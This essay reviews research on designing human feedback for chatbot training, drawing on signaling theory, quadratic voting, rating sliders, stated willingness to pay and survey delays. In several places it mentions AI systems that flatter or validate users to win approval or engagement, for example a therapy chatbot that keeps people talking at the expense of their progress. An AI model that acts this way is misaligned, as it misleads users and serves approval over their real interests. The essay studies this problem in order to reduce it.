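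*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how much foresight a user needs to steer an algorithm this way when they don't fully control their own behavior. In the model, the user has a reflective self that decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers and an impulsive self that determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm is optimized for engagement, though the same mathematics applies if it is optimized for approval. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

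The algorithm can offer a tempting item or a valued one. One user gets a reward of 6 from the tempting item and 10 from the valued one, but stays twice as long with the tempting one. (In Shirali's notation the expected length of a stay is 1/α, so the tempting item's α is 0.5 times the valued item's.) Other users really prefer the tempting item, and at first the algorithm can't tell the two kinds of user apart. If there are enough of the second kind, it starts by offering everyone the tempting item. The first user can correct it by refusing the item, but gives up a reward of 6 each time.

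Refusing pays off only if the user looks far enough ahead. Shirali multiplies rewards by a factor γ for each step they lie in the future, which gives the user an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. A user who refuses gets 0 now and 10 at every later step. A user who gives in gets 6 at every step. Refusing is better if

10γ/(1 − γ) > 6/(1 − γ), which means γ > 0.6.

This corresponds to a horizon of more than 2.5 steps. In general, the critical horizon is the valued reward divided by the difference between the two rewards, so it grows quickly as the rewards get closer. With rewards of 9 and 10, it is 10 steps. A user whose horizon is too short accepts the tempting item every time, and the algorithm keeps offering it.

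Now suppose the user can also click a small button to show disinterest, at a cost of 1. The click tells the algorithm which type of user this is, so the user no longer has to refuse the tempting item outright. They only have to accept it a little less than half the time, because at half the time an item that holds them twice as long would be as good for the algorithm as the valued one. At the first step they now expect about 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, where before they got 0. Clicking beats giving in if

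2 + 10γ/(1 − γ) > 6/(1 − γ), which means γ > 0.5.

The critical horizon falls from 2.5 to 2.0 steps. Shirali concludes that even a small costly signal, such as an extra click, can make it much easier for users to get what they want.

The formula shows that the button helps more when it takes less effort to press. With a cost of c, the critical horizon in this example is (10 − (3 − c))/4. A button with a cost of 0 would lower it to 1.75 steps, and one with a cost of 2 would lower it only to 2.25. At a cost of 3 the benefit is gone, and Shirali's theorem assumes that the cost is below that level. The button helps because it lets the user object to an item without having to walk away from it, and the effort of clicking only reduces that benefit. The result is therefore a reason to add a separate "not what I wanted" button, but not to make an existing button harder to press.

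Friction has no benefit in this model because Shirali's assumptions rule out misuse. Users always engage with their favorite item and never click the button on it. They click the button on another item only if they also refuse that item often enough to discourage the algorithm from showing it. This excludes people who click by accident, out of boredom or to mislead. A little friction might keep some of them from clicking a real button, but the model can't show how large that benefit would be or whether it would outweigh the longer horizon.

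Shirali also assumes that users know their own rewards, that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, and that the reflective self does the clicking. The last assumption is the hardest for a developer worried about flattery to accept, because a thumbs-up for a compliment may well come from the impulsive self.

### Whether the effort is wasted

Even friction that sorts raters perfectly makes people spend effort that benefits nobody directly. Economists call this burning money and have studied it alongside cheap talk, which means messages that take no money or effort to send.

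In the standard game, which Crawford and Sobel introduced in 1982, a sender knows a number between 0 and 10 and a receiver tries to guess it. The sender wants the guess to be too high by some amount b. A rater is in a similar position if they want the model to move further in their direction than the developer thinks is right. Someone who finds a reply slightly too formal might call it terrible. Because the receiver expects exaggeration, free messages can only be vague. When b is 1, the sender can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 3, and when b is 4, they can't convey anything.

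In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) let the sender burn money as well as send a free message. The sender can then reveal the exact number by burning more when it is higher. In the version that de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested in the laboratory in *Money talks?*, full revelation requires burning 2b times the number, or 10 points on average when b is 1. Compared with the vague free message, the perfect information saves the sender and the receiver only about 3 points each, so together they are worse off.

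This result extends beyond the example. In *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning*, Karamychev and Visser (2016) proved under fairly general conditions that revealing everything by burning money is never the sender's best option. In a large class of these games, including the standard one, the best strategy doesn't reveal any number exactly, and the sender burns money, if at all, only to shift the boundaries between vague messages or to add another message. In *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) corrected an error in the original analysis and showed that when burning is possible, free messages can influence the receiver only if they could also do so without it.

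People in the laboratory were also reluctant to burn money. De Haan and colleagues recruited 220 students, who played 45 rounds as either senders or receivers. In the main version, senders could state any number for free and burn up to 100 points. When b was 1, they mostly burned nothing. They exaggerated and the receivers discounted their messages, but the free messages still carried more information than the standard theory predicts. A model in which people dislike lying fitted the results best.

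As b rose from 1 to 4, the correlation between the message and the receiver's guess fell from 0.94 to 0.45, and senders with high numbers burned more. The messages they paid for were less exaggerated, and receivers trusted them more.

This suggests that developers could try simply asking raters how much a choice matters before adding friction. Raters may answer fairly honestly if they have little to gain from exaggerating, and friction is easier to justify where they have a lot to gain. The comparison with ratings isn't exact, though, because senders chose how much to burn, so the amount conveyed information that a fixed delay can't. Senders also earned more when the receiver believed them, while a rater of a shared model has no such reward.

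*Efficient Voting with Penalties* (Kwiek, 2017) examines when it is worth wasting people's effort to learn how strongly they feel. A group chooses between two options, and the vote's designer can impose penalties, such as waiting or tedious tasks. The goal is to maximize the total benefit to the people who get their way, minus everyone's penalties. If everyone cares about the same amount, an ordinary majority vote with no penalties is best. If many people are almost indifferent and a few care a great deal, penalties can be worthwhile.

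The exact condition uses the distribution of intensities. Let F(x) be the share of voters whose intensity is below x, and let f(x) be the density of voters at x. In the simplest case, where how much someone minds the penalty has nothing to do with how many units of it they would accept to get their way, everything depends on

H(x) = (1 − F(x)) / f(x).

Once the penalties needed to keep people honest are subtracted, giving more influence to a voter of intensity x adds H(x) to the group's welfare, rather than x. Giving extra weight to strong feelings therefore increases welfare on balance if H rises with x and reduces it if H falls. Kwiek warns that a large variance in intensity isn't enough to make H rise. The important feature is the combination of many voters near zero and a long tail of extreme ones.

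Kwiek also examines a simple participation cost, which works much like a login or a delay. In a group of seven, the cost keeps anyone whose preference is less than 30% as strong as the average from voting. This is never the best possible system, but it beats free majority voting if the strength of people's preferences varies widely enough. Chatbot users' preferences plausibly vary that much, since most users hardly care which of two drafts they get, but a developer would have to survey its users to find out.

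Waste matters less when a few raters affect a model that millions use. Kwiek covers this with a variation in which each voter represents a number of identical people who bear no penalty. If each voter represents 99 others, the penalties count for only 1% as much. In the recipe example, the 100 remaining raters spend a total of 1,100 seconds, only slightly more than the 1,000 seconds that all users spent tapping before. But this variation assumes that voters have the same preferences as the people they represent. With a selection effect, the developer would save users' time but rely on unrepresentative raters.

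The kind of penalty also matters. In one of Kwiek's examples, where intensities of preference are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a penalty that everyone minds equally isn't worth imposing, but one that people mind less the more they care is, and it does better than majority voting. Similarly, in Spence's original setup, the signal came more easily to the people the employer was looking for.

Asking for a written reason may make feedback more believable because giving one is easier for users who care. They have usually already noticed what was wrong with an answer, while users who don't care have to go back and find something. Waiting isn't easier for users who care, and if busy people use the chatbot for more important things, a wait could deter the users with the most at stake. The advantage of written reasons may not last, however, because AI can now write a plausible reason for anyone.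 Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect many kinds of mental effort to lose signaling power in this way.

### Honest signals that cost honest people nothing

Biologists have long disagreed about whether a signal must burden the signaller to be honest. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is an honest sign of quality because only a high-quality peacock can bear the burden, an idea that became known as the Handicap Principle. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* recounts that biologists disputed the principle until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model and concluded that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

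In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) call the principle erroneous and try to explain how it still became the leading account of honest signals. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) propose an alternative in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

Whether a cost makes feedback more believable depends on who bears it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo require only that faking a signal have a real net cost. Spence's model also allows for this. If the more productive workers enjoyed studying, education would have no net cost for them, but it would still identify them as long as less productive workers found it too hard. A ten-second delay fits this standard poorly because it burdens sincere raters as much as insincere ones.

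A developer could instead ask raters to do something that is easy to do sincerely and hard to fake, such as tapping the sentence that decided their choice. This takes a couple of seconds for someone who read both answers and longer for someone who didn't.

A feedback system could also let each choice set the style of the next ten replies the user receives. A rater who picks at random, or claims a preference they don't have, may then get ten replies in a style they don't want, while a sincere rater loses nothing. This wouldn't deter someone who votes from an account they never otherwise use. It also wouldn't reduce flattery, because a user who enjoys compliments would choose them sincerely and get ten more flattering replies.

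## Charging for answers with time, votes or money

A fixed ten-second delay is the same whatever the user thinks of a reply. Some designs instead require raters to give up more to express a strong opinion than a mild one. Raters then choose how much to give up as well as whether to respond, and the amount may show how strongly they feel. Researchers have tried this with waiting time and votes. They have also asked raters to state their preferences in dollars, although nobody had to pay.

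### Extra seconds for extreme ratings

In 2019 Ofer Tchernichovski, Lucas Parra, Dalton Conley and colleagues published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which extreme ratings took longer to give. Princeton University's *Yelp ratings get better when they cost something* (2019) summarizes the experiment, and a patent, *Rating device that imposes differential time costs to improve information quality* (2023), gives most of the numbers.

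The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to play a driving game. Players collected coins worth one real cent each and had to take a ferry whenever they came to a lake. Each crossing, including the wait, took between 2 and 40 seconds, with every duration equally likely. After each crossing, players had to rate the ferry from 0 to 100 before they could drive on. The game ended after 15 minutes, so slow ferries and slow ratings both left less time to collect coins. The average player took about 17 ferries.

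There were six groups of 40 players. One group rated by clicking anywhere on a bar, which took the same time for every score. The other five groups held down a button to move a slider, which started at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, depending on the group. The slider moved at a constant speed, so a rating took longer the further it was from the starting point, though always less than three seconds. Players could also submit the starting value without touching the slider.

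Ratings from the click bar bunched near the top and averaged 78, even though slow ferries were as common as fast ones. The researchers measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in ratings that crossing times explained. When the slider started at 50 or 75, R² was about twice as high as with the click bar. Sliders that started at 0, 25 or 100 did not improve R² by a statistically significant amount.

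To see how many ratings a crowd needs, the researchers sorted the crossings into 20 bands by duration and averaged random samples of the ratings in each band. The averages reached an R² of 75% with about 20 ratings per band from the click bar, or about six from the slider that started at 75. Needing fewer ratings mostly helps whoever is waiting for them to come in. It doesn't necessarily save raters time. If a click takes one second and a slider rating takes three, the totals are 20 seconds for the click bar and 18 for the slider.

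The researchers then had three more groups of 40 players use sliders that slowed down as they moved away from the starting point, so the most extreme ratings took longer, up to 10 seconds. Fewer ratings bunched at the top, but R² didn't improve. Players were willing to hold the button down for a very high score but not for a very low one. In a simulation, ratings from the slower sliders helped a dispatcher find the fastest ferries sooner. They didn't help it avoid the slowest ones, and with two of the three starting points they made it take longer to do so.

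The researchers suspected that players with little to gain from rating would not want to spend 10 seconds on it. They tested this with a faster game in which ferries from three companies brought the coins, and they led players to believe that accurate ratings would increase their earnings. In this game R² was highest with the steep slider, the only one significantly better than the click bar. The separating condition implies something similar, since people will spend more time on a rating when they think being heard is worth more. But the constant-speed slider that started at 50 clearly beat the click bar in only one of the two games, and with 40 people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

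### Why ferries are easier to rate than chatbots

The slider improved the data by making different players' ratings more comparable, not by making players better at telling fast ferries from slow ones. Each player's own ratings matched crossing times about equally well in every group. Suppose one player rates a ten-second crossing 95 and a stricter player rates it 60. A slider that starts at 75 draws both ratings toward 75. This would explain why the best starting point was 75, close to the average rating of 76.5, and why starting at 0 or 100 helped so little even though those sliders also took time to move.

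If the main problem is that some raters are more generous than others, a developer may be able to fix it without friction by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings. This works only for people who leave several ratings. The ferry players did, but most chatbot users don't, so a shared starting point could be more useful for them.

Drawing ratings together made sense in the game because everyone wanted a fast ferry, so disagreement between players about the same crossing was mostly noise. Chatbot users can disagree because they want different things, and the developer needs to know about those differences.

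Suppose 100 people rate a recipe. Ninety give it 75, and ten give it 0 because it ignored their allergy, so the average is 67.5. Now the developer adds a slider that starts at 75, and half of the ten leave it there because moving it to 0 is too much trouble. The average rises to about 71, and half of the serious complaints disappear. The ferry players' reluctance to wait for low scores suggests that this is a real risk. To discourage easy praise without losing complaints, a developer could use a slider that slows down only above its starting point, which the patent also covers.

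The researchers also tried giving more weight to ratings that took longer to enter. Across all the constant-speed sliders, this raised R² from about 0.19 to 0.27, partly because it ignored players who hadn't moved the slider. For a chatbot, the same weighting would give more influence to people with extreme views. That may be what the developer wants, but the ferry experiment can't show that this weighting is right, because it involved no differences in taste.

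Conley told Princeton University that making ratings as easy as possible is counterproductive, and so is forcing everyone to give one. The experiment tested only part of this, because every player had to submit a rating and so nobody could respond to the slower slider by leaving.

Some of the same researchers later made rating voluntary in another ferry game and, for half of it, paid players a small bonus for each rating (Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues, 2023, *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas*). The bonus raised the share of rides that players rated from 35% to 70%. Among players who rated often enough to measure, those who rated more when paid had an average R² of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for those the bonus didn't affect. In a simpler game without ferries, the corresponding averages were 0.65 and 0.31.

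The bonus brought in more ratings from people who were already good judges but didn't usually bother to rate. It didn't seem to make anyone a better judge. This is a reason not to conclude from the 2019 slider experiment that harder ratings are better in general, though it isn't a replication, because extreme ratings took no extra time here. Making extreme answers take longer helped in the slider experiment, where everyone had to respond. When people could choose whether to respond, it helped to pay them to do so.

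### Votes with a rising price

Quadratic voting lets people express stronger opinions by casting several votes on the same issue, but v votes use v² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9.

The square makes the number of votes follow the strength of the preference. Let u be how much a rater would gain from getting their way on an issue, and suppose they think each vote raises the chance of that by p. Then v votes are worth p × u × v to them. If a credit is worth λ to them, those votes cost λv². The rater keeps buying votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth. The cost of one more vote is about 2λv, so they stop when

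2λv = pu, which means v = pu / (2λ).

If p and λ are the same for everyone, a rater who cares twice as much casts twice as many votes. Other pricing rules don't have this property. If the total price were the cube of the number of votes, the rater would stop when 3λv² = pu, and someone who cared four times as much would cast only twice as many votes. If every vote cost the same, a rater with a fixed budget would spend all of it on the issue they cared about most.

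In the original version of the idea, voters pay for votes with money. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) showed that the simple argument above is flawed, because p isn't the same for everyone when all voters choose their best strategy. But it also proved, for a slightly modified version of the problem, that quadratic voting is efficient in the limit as the number of voters grows, meaning that the side with more at stake in total wins.

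Surveys usually replace money with a fixed budget of credits that respondents can't use for anything else. Suppose a chatbot company gives each user 100 credits to spend on four possible changes, and one user cares about them in the proportions 4, 2, 2 and 1.

| Possible change | How much it matters | Votes | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for allergies before suggesting recipes | 4 | 8 | 64 |
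| Give shorter answers | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Ask fewer follow-up questions | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Use British spelling | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The user can't do better than this. Giving up the eighth vote on allergies would free 15 credits, enough for two more votes on spelling, but the user would lose 4 in value and gain only 2. If every vote cost 10 credits, the user would put all ten votes on allergies and the company would learn nothing about the other three changes.

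Suppose a second user cares about the same changes in the same proportions, but only a tenth as much. They have the same budget and nothing else to spend it on, so they cast the same votes. Quadratic voting with free credits therefore measures how much someone cares about an issue relative to the other issues on the list, but not whether they care about it more than other people do.

This is a serious limitation for feedback on single answers. In the example of the two recipes, 900 people had a mild preference and mostly chose A, while 100 had a strong preference and mostly chose B. If that is the only question, everyone spends all 100 credits on it and casts ten votes, so A wins by the same margin as when everyone tapped. The credits help only if the 900 have something else they would rather spend them on.

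Chatbot users also see comparisons one at a time, so they would have to guess whether something more important will come up next week before deciding how many credits to spend today. Quadratic voting is therefore better suited to an occasional survey about how the chatbot should behave than to a button under every reply. The company would also have to stop people from opening extra accounts, because 100 credits buy 10 votes on an issue from one account but 20 when split evenly among four.

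### Testing the votes against behavior

Several experiments have compared quadratic voting with Likert scales, the ordinary survey scales that run from, say, "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor." Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers have mostly checked the answers against what people do with money.

Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) summarizes experiments that a group at the University of Illinois ran on Mechanical Turk. Participants used either quadratic voting or a Likert scale to give their opinions on social causes or on aspects of watching a video. The researchers then entered participants in a lottery for $35 and asked how much of the prize they would donate to each cause or toward each aspect of the video. The quadratic votes matched the donations significantly better than the Likert answers. Quadratic voting worked better with medium or large budgets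 of credits than with small ones.

A third experiment tested the method's two parts, the budget and the quadratic price, separately. Neither a budget with a constant price per vote nor a quadratic price without a budget gave results significantly different from the Likert scale's. The group concluded that quadratic voting needs both parts, but they call these results preliminary, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. The donation task may also favor quadratic voting, because dividing $35 among several causes is a lot like dividing credits among them. Some people may have split the money the way they had just split their votes.

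The tests in *Who cares?* by Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) are harder to explain that way. The researchers surveyed 3,551 Americans from a panel designed to represent the population, asking about ten policies such as gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage. One group answered on a Likert scale. A second group used the same scale and also said how important each issue was to them personally. The third group used quadratic voting, with 100 credits each.

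Respondents could then give part of a $100 prize they might win to one of four groups advocating for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, the researchers invited some of them back and gave them the chance to write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. Someone who says they strongly favor a higher minimum wage but writes nothing may not care much about it.

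The Likert scale did reasonably well. People at the ends of the scale donated and wrote more than people in the middle. But on gun control, a large share of respondents chose the strongest level of support, and the scale couldn't show which of them cared enough to act. Quadratic voting separated these respondents by how many votes they cast, and those who cast more tended to donate more. It predicted donations better than the Likert scale did, and the difference was statistically significant. Results from the later tasks were in the same direction, but they came from fewer respondents and were more uncertain. Adding the question about importance to the Likert scale seemed to help a little, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the six outcomes.

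Quadratic voting took more effort to learn. Respondents watched a 90-second video explaining it, and 6% dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups. Cavaillé and colleagues found no sign that party or ideology predicted who left, and they note that an earlier test, *Quadratic voting in the wild* by Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), found no increase in dropouts. But the respondents were members of a survey panel, and a chatbot user who sees a training video before a feedback form may just close the form. Cheng and colleagues (2025) also see the mental effort as an obstacle to wider use.

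A budget can also add errors. Cavaillé and colleagues point out that someone with too few credits for everything they care about may take votes away from an issue at random. The researchers also chose the ten policies, as a company would choose the changes on its list. If the list leaves out what a user cares about most, they spend their credits on something else, and the company may mistake this for a strong preference.

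### Putting a price on a better answer

One advantage of money over credits is that a dollar means roughly the same thing from one question to the next. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses money to examine a problem with training on plain choices.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm trained only on choices can always find the model a person likes best. The core of the proof is that people with different priorities can make the same choices. Suppose a company has to pick between two models that are identical except that model A gives better medical answers and model B has better spelling. One person thinks the medical answers matter more, and another, perhaps someone who uses the chatbot only to edit text, thinks the spelling does. If both compare the models' answers one request at a time, they both prefer A's medical answer and B's spelling. An algorithm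 trained only on these choices can't tell the two people apart, so it picks the same model for both and is wrong for one of them. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the two people would keep making the same ones.

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't solve this problem, because it uses only the share of people who prefer each answer. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer with an obvious typo fixed or with dangerous medical advice removed, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large.

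To measure the size of an improvement, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to pick the better of two answers and state the most they would be willing to pay to get it instead of the worse one. They then trained on the amounts. If w is the stated amount for moving from one answer to the other, training minimizes

(score of better answer − score of worse answer − w)²

so the gap between the scores moves toward w. An improvement worth $5 counts five times as much as one worth $1.

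Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers. They estimated, rather than measured, that stating an amount made each pair take about 6% to 10% longer. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices.

That figure shows that the stated amounts weren't just noise, which had been one of the main worries about asking for them, but they may still not reflect true preferences. A model trained to predict stated amounts should do it better than a model that never saw any, even if the labelers were all exaggerating in the same way.

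In a better test, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers which of two whole models they preferred, keeping the task manageable by using pairs that differed on only three requests. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases, and in those the amounts led to the preferred model 92% of the time and the choices 33%. Choices were usually enough in this test, although the proof shows that they can't always be. The researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the difference may be somewhat smaller in a fresh test.

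The results were more mixed when they trained a small chatbot, Mistral-7B, on the real data. Both methods favored the better answer in about 51% to 52% of held-out pairs. Training on amounts did better when pairs were weighted by the stated amounts (57% against 53%), but worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (56% against 67%). This is expected if the method gives up small improvements to get large ones. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, a large relative gain, though the model still lost almost every comparison.

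### When nobody pays

The labelers never spent their own money. The only friction was the slightly longer task. Writing down $50 took no more effort than writing down 50 cents, so a high amount was cheap talk in the terms of the signaling experiments.

People often name higher amounts when they know they won't have to pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that stated and real willingness to pay aren't very different. Their method also removes some of the bias, because they divide each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. If someone would really pay 10, 20 and 40 cents for three improvements but writes $1, $2 and $4, the division gives the same values as it would for the real amounts.

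Uneven exaggeration is more of a problem. A labeler may write $20 for a correction to a medical answer because medicine sounds important, even though they would pay almost nothing for it. The same labeler may write 20 cents for better formatting, which is what they would actually pay. Dividing everything by the same number doesn't correct that distortion. The labelers also received bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to write what they thought others would consider reasonable. On a set of shared items, they agreed about 67% of the time.

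Economists have a standard method for getting people to state such amounts truthfully. The rater states a maximum, someone draws a price at random, and the rater buys at that price if it is no higher than the maximum. Raters do best by stating what the thing is worth to them, since a higher maximum could make them overpay and a lower one could make them miss a good deal. The method is awkward to apply to chatbot answers because anyone who has compared two answers has already read the better one and has no reason to buy it. The rater would have to be buying something else, such as more answers of that kind in the future.

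Real payments would also give more influence to people with more money. A user on a high income might readily pay $5 for a slightly better answer, while a poorer user hesitates to pay 50 cents for one they badly need. Dividing each user's amounts by their standard deviation corrects for this, but it also removes differences in how much users care about the answers. If one user's amounts are all ten times another's, the division makes them equal whether the first user is ten times richer or cares ten times as much. A fixed budget of 100 credits has the same effect.

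This matters less for Whitfill and Slocum's purpose. They treat the labelers as helping to describe a single set of preferences, the developer's, and want to know which improvements are large and which are small. Each labeler's amounts therefore only need to be in proportion to the size of the improvements. The issue would matter a lot for a company that used stated amounts to decide between groups of users who want different things.

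### Rewording the scale

Some of the trouble with ratings comes from the labels on the scale, which a platform can change without asking raters for more effort. On many platforms, five stars has come to mean that nothing went wrong. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, Garg and Johari (2018) tested whether different labels would recover some of the lost information.

The researchers worked with a large online labor market where clients rate freelancers after a job. For 90 days, the site added an optional question to the feedback form, and the researchers varied its wording at random. One version asked for a rating from 0 to 5. Another asked the same question but offered "Terrible," "Mediocre," "Good," "Great," "Phenomenal" and "Best possible freelancer!" Other versions asked clients to compare the freelancer with their expectations or with others they had hired.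 All the verbal scales had more positive options than negative ones, so that clients could be kind to an average freelancer without giving them the top rating.

When the answer options were numbers, 80.6% of freelancers got the highest rating, compared with fewer than 36% when the options were words. Ratings on the new question also didn't rise during the test, whereas ratings on a numerical scale the site had introduced earlier rose by about 0.3 points out of five over a similar period.

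The ferry players who used the click bar also bunched their ratings near the top, and a slower slider partly fixed this. Descriptive labels may have much the same effect, since they too give raters a shared idea of what each point means, without making them hold down a button. Random ratings are also spread out, so a wider spread isn't valuable in itself. A developer would want to check, for example, that people who choose the top label are less likely to ask the same question again.

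How much a developer learns from even a thumbs button depends on how the question is worded. In *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems* (2019), Garg and Johari judge a yes-or-no rating system by how quickly it recovers the true ranking of the rated items. Suppose a developer asks "Was this answer OK?" and 97% of users say yes for one model and 95% for another. The developer needs about 770 ratings of each model for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the question is "Was this one of the best answers you've had this month?" and 30% say yes for one model and 20% for the other, about 150 ratings of each are enough.

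But the two questions may not rank models the same way. Flattery could do very well on a question about the best answer of the month, while a plain, correct answer to a tax question could do badly. Labels that describe consequences may be safer, such as "I could use this as it was" or "I had to start again." In side-by-side comparisons, "much better" might similarly become "the other answer would have caused me a problem." Someone who doesn't care could still click on that label, but they would have to say something specific and false, and the signaling experiments suggest people dislike doing that.

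## Slowing raters down and asking for reasons

Friction may also change a rater's mind. Someone who has to wait ten seconds before giving a thumbs-up might reread the reply and notice that it never answered the question. Developers would want this effect most, because it improves the judgment of the same raters without introducing a selection effect.

When feedback is voluntary, though, adding friction may lower approval only because hasty raters stop responding. The clearest evidence therefore comes from surveys and paid tasks in which about as many people answer with the friction as without it.

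### Delays in online surveys

In 2010 Kapelner and Chandler tested two ways of slowing down Mechanical Turk workers as they filled in a survey. One version kept the "continue" button inactive for a while. The other also faded in the text at 250 words a minute, so that nobody could jump straight to the answer options. *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down* (Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues, 2014) reports that the delays improved answer quality but made more people quit, and that the fading text had the larger effect on both.

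Revilla and colleagues then tried similar delays on an online survey panel in Mexico, with 200 to 250 people in each of eight groups. Some people had to wait for a button to become active. Some saw the text appear letter by letter. Others saw the question first, then the answer options, and finally the button to move on. Half of the groups also took a reading test that let them set their own pace. The researchers expected this to spare fast readers some frustration, but 73% of the people who took the test ended up with a pace below 250 words a minute. The median time to finish the survey rose from 22 or 23 minutes to between 33 and 39.

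Adding a delay cut the share of people who gave the same answer all the way down at least one of three lists of questions from 10–12% to 3–8%. Showing the question before the options also made people contradict themselves less. The researchers measured this mainly by repeating 16 questions about drinks at the end with the scale reversed. The average contradiction score fell by more than a fifth, but the median hardly moved, so the improvement came mostly from the most careless people.

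Around a third of people quit the survey even without a delay. Showing the question first didn't raise that share, so its benefit probably came from people answering more carefully. The effect of the inactive button is harder to judge because more people quit when the researchers combined it with the reading test: 47%, against 30% in the matching group without a delay. Some of the improvement among those who finished may therefore be due to who quit. People facing the inactive button also tried to click it early about 17 to 24 times over 87 pages, which suggests that many of them were just waiting for it to become active.

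Between 29% and 41% of people in the delayed groups complained about the survey's speed, compared with 5% to 8% in the other groups. The people in the delayed groups put up with the delay once, for a panel they had joined, but a chatbot user would have less reason to tolerate the same delay under every reply.

### A night to think it over

Economists have tested much longer delays. To learn what people would pay for something that isn't on sale, they usually describe it in an interview and ask for an immediate answer. Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines with Time*, gave half their respondents a night to think.

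The researchers interviewed 400 people in Hue, Vietnam, in 2003. Each person got six cards, and each card offered a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine or neither. The vaccines differed in price, how well they worked and how long they lasted. Half of the respondents marked their cards during the interview. The other half kept the cards overnight, spent an average of 37 minutes on them and answered the next day. Nearly half of this group discussed the decision with their spouse.

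The researchers measured consistency by counting people who made at least one preference error, such as reversing a choice when asked the same question a few minutes later, or rejecting a vaccine at a low price and accepting it at a higher one. Of the 200 people who answered on the spot, 22 made an error, compared with 14 of the 200 who took the cards home. That difference is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), partly because about half the respondents answered so uniformly, such as by always choosing neither vaccine, that they had little chance to contradict themselves. The researchers also let the on-the-spot group revise their cards overnight, and the number with errors fell from 22 to 18.

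The effect on the answers themselves was much larger. The median amount people would pay for the best cholera vaccine fell from $14.40 to $7.02 in the overnight group, in a city where the typical household in the survey earned $97 a month. The overnight group had fewer university graduates (11% against 26%), and graduates were willing to pay more. But based on how much the amounts varied with education within the overnight group, this difference would explain only about 35 cents of the gap.

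Cook and colleagues estimated what people would pay for vaccines with twelve combinations of disease, effectiveness and duration. Although the amounts roughly halved, the two groups ranked all twelve in the same order. If chatbot feedback works the same way, time to think would matter more for a thumbs-up, where the user decides whether a reply was good enough, than for a side-by-side choice, where only the order counts. But the cards stated each vaccine's strengths in plain numbers. With chatbot replies, time to think might also change the order, because a user might prefer a flattering reply at first and a correct one the next day.

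*Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) combined the Vietnamese results with similar studies in India, Bangladesh and Mozambique. A night to think lowered what people would pay for their own vaccine by 41% on average, or 36% without one extreme estimate from Vietnam. In Kolkata, it raised the share who felt "very certain" of their answer about a cholera vaccine from 68% to 86%, but did not change certainty about a typhoid vaccine. Almost everyone completed the second interview, so a selection effect can't explain the lower amounts. Some earlier studies, but not all, found the same pattern. In Ghana, extra time lowered what people would pay for a sewer connection only among households that already had running water.

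The researchers list seven possible reasons for the drop. People may want to please the interviewer, for example, or forget what else they need the money for, or consult their family once they have the chance. The data are evidence against the simplest explanation, that more thought leads to more doubt. Among people who had the night to think, those who thought for longer didn't give lower answers, and those who had talked it over wanted the vaccine slightly more, if anything. Simply getting away from an interviewer who had spent up to half an hour describing a vaccine may explain much of the drop.

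A chatbot user who has just read a compliment is in a similar position. Ten more seconds on the same screen won't get them away from the compliment, but asking again the next day might. We still wouldn't know which answer was truer, because none of these studies had a comparison group that was offered a real vaccine for real money. The overnight answers were somewhat more consistent and often more certain, but that doesn't prove people would have acted on them.

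### What algorithms learn from hurried choices

Most feedback is closer to the other extreme, a choice made in a second or two. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, point out that designers of recommendation systems hope to learn people's preferences, but the systems predict clicks, which can be mindless. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, examine how training on such clicks affects an algorithm.

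In one experiment, people chose films that strangers seemed to recommend. The researchers assigned the strangers' names at random, so that some strangers appeared to belong to the participant's own group and others didn't. Participants favored films recommended by their own group, and did so more when rushed. A recommendation algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked outsiders' recommendations lower than one trained on the unhurried choices did.

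In the researchers' model, u is how much a person would really like an item, g is 1 if it comes from an outsider and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the bias, which grows when people hurry:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g)))

For example, if an item with u = 2 comes from a person's own group, they click on it 88% of the time. If it comes from an outsider, they click on it 86% of the time when unhurried (b = 0.1) and 77% when rushed (b = 0.4). An algorithm given only the rushed clicks substantially underestimates how much people like the outsider's item.

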